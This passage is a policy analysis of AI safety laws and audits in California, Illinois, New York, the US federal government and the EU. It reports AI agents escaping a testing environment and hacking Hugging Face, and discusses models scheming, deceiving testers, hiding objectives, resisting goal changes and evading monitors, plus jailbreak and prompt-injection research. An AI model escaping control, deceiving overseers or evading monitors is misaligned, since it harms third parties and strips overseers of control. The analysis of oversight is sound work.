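In July Senator Scott Wiener rewrote and broadened SB 53 to follow the group's "trust, but verify" approach, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Two of SB 1047's sponsors also sponsored SB 53, along with a group called the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. A sponsor said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. That may explain why Newsom signed SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

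Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model it releases. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, these summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

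According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers must explain "whether and how" they deal with risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. To comply, a developer needs to know what it did, what it found, and whether both match what it published. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An officer who would have hesitated to sign SB 1047's certificate can comply with SB 53 by admitting what the company does not know.

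### Who checks the reports?

SB 53 can be criticized for having no systematic way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. The final law requires no outside audit, as legislators removed an audit requirement shortly before passing the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no duty to test a model or inspect a company.

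In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach, which co-author Cuéllar had helped to devise. They argue that legislators can entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by acting too late, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies have the power to check what the companies say. Whistleblowers can also report gaps between a company's framework and its actual practice.

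This is a good argument for starting with disclosure but a less convincing answer to the criticism. A power to check accomplishes little if nobody has the staff or the access to use it, and a whistleblower can reveal only what someone inside the company has noticed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they call the law a first step.

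The first serious test of the law's reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

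Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, even if it hurt no one. The requirement applied only if the incident had "demonstrably" increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The older definition would have given officials a better argument for demanding a report, but OpenAI could still have disputed that the incident met this condition.

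The Attorney General does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026. That could mean that developers are complying, or that nobody can tell whether they are.

The Hugging Face incident changed several minds. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including some he had vetoed two years earlier. These rules include an emergency "kill switch" and independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

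The recommendations came out in November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and let officials order an immediate shutdown. They would give the state far more power than the final version of SB 1047, but the summary does not mention restoring the requirement that developers provide reasonable assurance that a model is safe.

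Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that removed the exemption in 2024. On 7 December she introduced AB 1, a bill that would put many of the recommendations into law. The Attorney General is a co-sponsor. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with outside evaluators working inside the companies "and actual enforcement".

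## What will the new outside audits of AI developers check?

Bauer-Kahan's bill would send outside evaluators into AI companies in California, but Illinois has already enacted a milder version of the idea. Under SB 315, which became law in July 2026, the largest developers must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. In September six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors too, and have since agreed to do so by 31 December. Both sets of auditors will mainly check whether a company does what it said it would do. These checks are useful, but they don't establish that the company's models are safe, although people who see "audit" in a headline may well assume they do.

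### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a specific set of 200 tests before each release and have two senior officers sign the results. An auditor checking compliance compares the logs and signatures with that promise. An auditor checking safety has to judge whether those were the right tests and how much danger remains after the model passes them, and there are no agreed criteria for doing so.

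An auditor can be much more confident in a company's conduct than in its model. Suppose a framework requires the developer to search for hidden objectives with the most successful tool in *AuditBench*, which found the planted behaviour in 58 per cent of runs. If the auditor is 95 per cent sure that the developer ran the search properly, the chance that the search was run properly and would have found a hidden objective is 0.95 × 0.58, or about 55 per cent. A reader who mistook the auditor's 95 per cent for the chance of finding a hidden objective would put the chance of a miss at 5 per cent instead of about 45 per cent.

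Accountants have faced a similar confusion for decades. They call it the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit does and what auditors do. A clean opinion means that a company's accounts fairly present its finances. Many readers take it to mean that the company is honest or unlikely to fail, so when a company collapses months after a clean opinion, they question whether the audit was useful.

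Readers are sometimes right to expect more from an audit than they get. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter surveyed auditors and the public in New Zealand and divided the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors deliver into three parts. She attributed about half of it to work that auditors could reasonably do but that the standards didn't require, which is the only part that stricter standards can close. She attributed about a third to expectations that no audit could meet, and the rest to auditors doing the required work badly.

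The same division is useful for AI. No audit can currently confirm that a model has no hidden objective. But an expert could give a useful opinion on the quality of a developer's tests, as METR did for Anthropic's risk report. If a law doesn't require that opinion, its standard is inadequate.

### What the Illinois Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must be audited. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and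 more than 200 by 2030.

From 1 January 2028 these developers must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. It must describe, for example, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" while the company uses it internally. The second topic is close to alignment, but the Act requires developers only to describe their approach and sets no minimum standard for it.

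The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, so the first auditors may have little conduct to examine. Auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. A lead auditor signs the report. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate or whether any model is safe. The audit covers only that section, so it leaves out the separate duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

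The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets and anything that bears on its cybersecurity, on public safety or on national security.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The developer still chooses the auditor and pays the bill, as companies do with their financial auditors. It must grant access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may insist that auditors read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. (An auditor checking compliance with a framework would not necessarily need the model's weights.)

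The Act doesn't define "financial interest", which may matter soon. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that backed the bill, says many people expect AI companies to use the Big Four accounting firms. One of them, PwC, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to businesses. It's unclear whether PwC could then audit OpenAI, because financial regulators have long rulebooks for such questions but Illinois has none for AI.

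Only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. Under the Illinois General Assembly's penalty clause, a company commits a violation if, for example, it fails to get the audit or fails to follow its own framework. A damning report doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, but it would help the Attorney General build a case.

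A developer can be penalized for breaking its own promises, so it has a reason to promise less. It can also change a promise it expects to break, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism may limit this, since anyone can compare the old framework with the new one.

### How the audit clause took shape

The clause went through the legislature quickly. State senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first version on 11 May 2026, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Under that version, auditors would assess the developer's "steps to comply", a phrase California's legislators had used in the last version of SB 1047. It included almost nothing about who the auditors should be. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, told a committee that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor".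 Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that later amendments drew on requests from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic.

| | Draft of 11 May | Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Method | "best practices" | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Auditor | No rules on competence or conflicts of interest | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest, no pay tied to results |
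| Findings | Any instance of noncompliance | "Material deviations" |
| What officials may see on request | The report, less only what federal law requires the developer to remove | The report, less whatever the Act lets the developer redact |

The amendments made the auditor more credible but the audit somewhat less demanding. The change in the last row is the most questionable. Companies have good reasons to keep security details from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from the officials who enforce the law, especially since the Act already exempts these reports from public records requests.

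The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, ten days after the audit clause first appeared, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one.

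### The complaint that no standards exist

Most of the technology industry's lobbying groups opposed the audit clause. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a group of technology executives, told senators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, wrote that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". CCIA, a third group, asked the governor to veto the bill in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether objective measures exist and whether the state could license organisations to apply them.

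Capitol News Illinois reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that legislators had looked into this and found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as big accounting firms that could do the work. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the industry's argument weak. The audit checks a developer against its own published framework, not a general standard of safety, and companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

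The Center is right about most of what the Act requires. Accountants have long had rules for reporting on whether an organisation met a written requirement, and they can use them to check that a developer ran the 200 tests it promised without knowing whether the tests are any good. But if a developer promises to release a model "only when the risk is low", the auditor has to accept the developer's own conclusion or form an independent view of the risk, for which there are no agreed standards. The Center itself warns that auditors can't meaningfully check commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input". How much an Illinois audit has to judge safety will therefore depend on how developers write their frameworks.

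The industry's objection also applies to a clause that neither side emphasized. The section under audit repeats SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model is aligned, the auditor has to consider whether that statement is false. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor can instead check what evidence the company had when it made the statement. A careful auditor will probably do that rather than try to determine the model's goals.

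NetChoice weakened its case by attacking a child safety rule and a ban on models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Neither was in the bill the Senate had passed five days earlier. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1 or 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, which is a fair question but would have suited an earlier version of New York's law.

### What New York took out

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version forbade a large developer to release a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the highest penalty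 from $30 million to $3 million.

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires no independent audit.

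If a law bans unreasonably dangerous releases, an audit of compliance with it is a safety audit, because the auditor can't report that the developer complied without judging how dangerous the model was. Without such a ban, a compliance audit checks the company's conduct. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments would have been accurate if New York had kept both the audit and the ban. Illinois adopted the audit without the ban, which makes the audit feasible but limits what anyone can learn from it.

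Illinois may still influence federal law. Like the other two states, it lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of its own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that only Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

### The White House accord

There is no such federal standard yet. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company is to have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator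 to do the same, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

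The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before they settle the standards for the controls that the auditors are supposed to assess. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards", so they are the companies' rules for their own controls, not rules for auditors. Nobody has announced a date for rules for auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Neither the accord nor the December statement appears to name anything that the auditors must certify.

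The White House's December statement has widened the gap between what people expect of the audits and what the audits will check. It describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", but under the accord the auditor checks only whether the controls work.

An auditor hired early can warn a company that a planned control will leave no evidence to check. But an auditor that helps design the controls will later be judging its own advice. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, raises this problem in *Schellman CEO* (2026) and objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors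 have a stake in the matter, since rules on who may audit would bring business to established firms, but they are right that the accord leaves these questions open.

An auditor could do useful work under the accord without judging a model's goals. The auditor could plant known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and count how many a monitoring system catches, or check that the system covers everything it should. Anthropic's July search for unauthorised access missed a batch of relevant transcripts, and an outsider who compared the list of searched files with the company's storage records might have noticed. A test with planted examples could show that a monitoring system catches the kinds of misbehaviour the auditor thought to plant, but not that it would catch a model trying to evade it.

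### A bill for federal testing

In September 2025, a year before the accord, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the government itself would have tested models. The two had called for a licensing body in 2023. Their bill would have created a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The bill would have banned anyone from releasing such a model without taking part, and fined violators at least $1 million a day.

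The department would have estimated the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control over a model, its use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and threats to critical infrastructure. It would also have estimated the likelihood of "scheming", where a model deceives people about its abilities or aims, or works to escape their oversight. Estimating the likelihood of scheming would have been close to a federal test for hidden objectives.

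However, the bill didn't require a model to pass. A developer that cooperated fully could have released its model even if the department found signs of scheming or couldn't tell whether the model was scheming. In that respect the bill had a soft premise, although it would have given examiners far more access than an Illinois auditor can count on. It would also have required the department to propose a permanent system to Congress, which could have included licensing, and at that point someone would have had to decide what counted as a pass. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, does not appear to have come to a vote, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

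### Grading the audit

Since audits can differ so much, their reports could at least state how thorough the auditor was. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, roughly as the best outside evaluators do now. At the second, they also examine the company, with much more access to unpublished information. The upper levels involve continuous checking, and the fourth is meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Rival states might want that sort of confidence before relying on an agreement.

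Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The higher levels depend on methods that still need research.

Such a scale would help with the expectation gap, because readers who see "level 1" are more likely to ask what the other levels are than readers who see only "audited". It would also expose companies that bought the cheapest audit available. But the levels mainly grade how well an auditor can check claims without relying on the company, and the company may not know its model's goals either. An Illinois auditor with good access might reach the second level on a developer's conduct and still be unable to offer any assurance about a hidden objective that the developer had failed to find.

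## What does the EU's duty of robustness require, and can it be met?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a provider may not sell one that falls short. This requirement applies to the product itself, whereas American auditors will mostly compare a company's conduct with its own promises. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

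The duty concerns how consistently a system performs, whatever its goals, so it should be easier to check than most strict conditions on AI. Even so, lawmakers postponed it less than a week before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were not finished.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page begins with the general duty. Paragraph 1 requires the appropriate level and adds that systems must "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no figures. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which would hardly be necessary if good ones existed. Under paragraph 3, providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metric behind the figure, in the instructions for use. (An inspector can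 at least check that the manual contains a number.)

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use backup systems to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its sale, they must also deal with feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs end up in the data it learns from. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks by unauthorised outsiders, including tampering with training data, extracting confidential information, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

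The Act's use of "robustness" can mislead readers from computer science. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that paragraph 4 deals with accidents and paragraph 5 with attacks. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave as intended when someone crafts inputs to make it fail, therefore belongs mainly under "cybersecurity" in the Act, while "robustness" covers only unintended problems. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act draws put resistance to attack under "technical robustness", but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act also counts accidents as threats, which could cause confusion because the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as evidence of cybersecurity.

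Other articles help define "appropriate". Providers must take into account the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and they may leave some risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law can't require a complex model to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all of them and attackers adapt to each new defence. A provider can therefore comply even if its system is imperfect, but it has to show that the imperfections are acceptable.

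### The advice lawmakers received

In September 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published its advice on the cybersecurity duty in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*. The report distinguishes a model from the system that contains it, which may also include databases, sensors, filters and a user interface. The duty applies to the whole system. The Joint Research Centre warned that methods for securing models have limits, but said a provider might still comply by reducing the risk elsewhere in the system.

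The report added that for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, it "may not be feasible" to comply at all. Lawmakers kept the duty anyway and wrote no exemption for such systems. That choice is defensible, since a system nobody can secure should arguably stay off the market when people's jobs or health depend on it. But it works only if someone can identify the systems that can't be secured.

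The wording did change between the Commission's proposal and the final law.

| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and faults | Systems "shall be resilient" | Systems "shall be as resilient as possible", with technical and organisational measures |
| What an attacker might alter | The system's use or performance | Its use, outputs or performance |
| Measures against AI-specific attacks | "prevent and control for" | "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" |
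| Weaknesses and attacks named | Poisoned training data, adversarial examples, model flaws | The same, plus poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality |
| Measurement | No provision | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods |

The longer list of verbs fits the Joint Research Centre's advice, because detecting an attack and responding to it often happen outside the model. However, the European Parliament adopted those verbs in June 2023, three months before the report came out, so the published report can't have prompted them.

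The change to the rule on errors is harder to interpret. Nolte and colleagues compare the two paragraphs of the final text and infer that the standard for errors is stricter, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest this is because providers have more control over errors than over attackers. The drafting history suggests the opposite. In 2021 both paragraphs required resilience without qualification, and lawmakers then softened the one on errors to require only as much resilience as possible. On that reading, only the duty to withstand attacks still requires a result, although the next sentence of paragraph 5 limits the technical solutions to what is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A court might well treat the two duties as roughly equal.

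### How well defences hold up

Researchers have known since 2013 that changing an image slightly, often in ways no person would notice, can make a model misclassify it. Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email.

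In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The original figures could have been accurate for the attacks tried, but they were weak evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it. A cybersecurity rule should account for such attackers.

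Commercial safeguards are stronger than most published ones, but they aren't secure either. In February 2026, Xander Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated attack had defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. The attack also got past a filter protecting OpenAI's GPT-5. It set off many alarms, so a company that watched for patterns across many conversations would have had a good chance of noticing it.

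The last finding supports the Joint Research Centre's advice to look at the whole system. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a model resists 99 per cent of individual attacks. An attacker who can try 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider blocks the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Blocking accounts therefore makes the system much safer even though the model is just as vulnerable, but the protection weakens if the attacker can open more accounts.

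A provider's good test results can therefore be little evidence that its system is robust. The $3/n$ rule doesn't help, because an attacker deliberately looks for inputs outside the tester's sample. An official can confirm that a system withstood a stated set of attacks, but not that it will withstand new ones.

### A brain scan reader under Article 15

Robustness to accidents is easier to test, although the provider first has to decide what to test for. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) treats robustness as depending on two choices rather than as a fixed property of a system. The first, "robustness of what", is which aspect of performance should stay stable. The second, "robustness to what", is which disturbances the system should withstand. For example, a filter that selects videos for children should almost never admit a harmful one, even if it also rejects many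 harmless ones. The users of a system that detects shoplifters may prefer false alarms to missed thefts.

Suppose an AI system flags head CT scans that may show bleeding, so that a radiologist reads them first. The system is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for such software. The provider tests the system on 10,000 scans, 500 of which show a bleed, and then repeats the test with a similar set of scans from a newer scanner.

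| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged, out of 500 | 475 | 400 |
| Bleeds missed | 25 | 100 |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged, out of 9,500 | 475 | 380 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 95.2% |

With the new scanner, the system flags 80 per cent of bleeds instead of 95, so it misses four times as many. Its overall accuracy has still risen slightly, because healthy scans are far more common and a small improvement on them outweighs a large decline on scans with bleeds. Article 15 lets the provider choose the metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its system look best. An official who asks Tamponi and colleagues' question, "robustness of what?", would insist on measuring the share of bleeds flagged.

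The provider then has to list the disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues mention the scanner model, the radiation dose, and the patient's size and other illnesses. A provider can test for each of these with scans from a range of hospitals and ordinary statistics. With 500 bleeds in the sample, the estimate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Another laboratory with access to suitable scans could repeat the test, so this part of the duty can be verified.

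It is still unclear whether 80 per cent is "appropriate", which depends mostly on the system's intended purpose. If radiologists read every scan within the hour and the system only changes the order, a missed bleed means a delay. A missed bleed could kill the patient if the hospital uses the system to decide which scans nobody needs to read. No single figure in Article 15 could suit both uses, let alone a credit-scoring program as well.

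The provider must also consider how performance will change over time. If the system continues to learn from radiologists' reports, and busy radiologists look less carefully at scans it has not flagged, they will miss some bleeds and the system will learn that those scans were healthy. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to reduce this risk, but only for systems that continue to learn. Nolte and colleagues argue that a fixed system may need similar attention, because paragraph 1 requires consistent performance and the system's accuracy can decline as hospitals buy new equipment.

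Paragraph 5 raises a different problem. Someone with access to the hospital's network could alter a scan so that the model overlooks a bleed, and nobody can guarantee that the model would withstand this. But the provider could have the scanner attach a digital signature to each image and make the system reject any image whose signature doesn't match. The attacker would then have to break into the scanner itself. Nolte and colleagues think the provider must assess each component separately, including the model, and then combine the results. This system could probably comply under either their approach or the Joint Research Centre's, even though its model is easy to fool.

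A language model that screens job applications has no such protection. The likely attacker is an applicant, and the system has to read what applicants write. A signature would prove who sent a CV, but not that the CV is free of hidden instructions to the model. The provider can reduce the harm by having a person review the model's decisions, or by letting the model extract facts without ranking anyone. If such measures leave too much risk, compliance may not be feasible for this system.

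### What the most capable models have to meet

Article 15 applies to a general-purpose model only when the model is part of a high-risk system. Providers of the most capable models have separate duties under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under Article 55, if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models against theft and attack. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 55 contains no duty of robustness against accidents. They suggest that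 this may have resulted from the political negotiations, since the Commission's original proposal did not cover general-purpose models. The omission is odd because such models also make mistakes on unfamiliar data, and those mistakes can spread to every product that uses the models.

The article's duties are broad, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns them into a procedure. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a framework for handling systemic risks and must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

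The company then evaluates each model for these risks, looking at both its capabilities and its propensities. Under the Code, propensities include misalignment with human intentions and a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. The company must use testing methods that at least match the state of the art and try to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. It must usually also bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe.

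The company then compares its findings with risk tiers that it defined in advance, allows a margin of safety, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it has to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withhold it. The company records the evidence and its reasons in a Model Report and, normally before release, sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

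This makes the Code stricter than the article it implements, turning a soft premise into a nearly strict one for companies that chose to sign. A signatory that can't tell whether its model might escape human control would have trouble going ahead, because not knowing the risk doesn't count as finding it acceptable.

The condition remains achievable because signatories write their own tiers. They may define them mainly by capability, so that a model counts as an acceptable risk because it can't yet work on its own for long enough to cause a catastrophe. METR relied mostly on this kind of argument in its review of Anthropic's risk report, but the argument will fail once models have the relevant capabilities. The AI Office can challenge a company's judgment, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is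 higher.

Signing the Code helps a company show that it complies with Article 55. Other companies must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55, as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). Only a harmonised standard, not the Code, can create a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard counts as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise.

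### Standards that did not arrive

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. It asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the timeline. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to deliver by April 2025 but missed the deadline. The Commission revised its request that June and set a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard, which appeared in October 2026, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The rest are still under development.

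A standard for robustness is hard to write because it has to cover AI used in scanners, CV screening and credit scoring, yet be specific enough to tell each provider what to do. Tamponi and colleagues found the existing technical report on the robustness of neural networks highly generic. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. They also doubted that the planned standards would be detailed enough.

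The EU postponed the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start. The EU gave the delayed standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including the brain scan reader.

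The Commission had first proposed that the duties apply only once standards or other guidance were ready, with those two dates as the latest possible. The final regulation fixes the dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing. Companies can be more certain of their deadlines, but they may have no certainty about how to comply.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed its requirements without correcting this. The postponement did leave Article 15's text unchanged. Whether its demands are excessive depends on the system, since the brain scan reader could meet them and the CV screener might not.

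The regulation also clarifies that a provider may keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the new dates, without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid improvements, including ones that would make a system more secure. Under another new clause, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This may reduce paperwork, but the provider's declaration under that Act must still cover those requirements, so someone must still decide whether the defences against adversarial examples are good enough.

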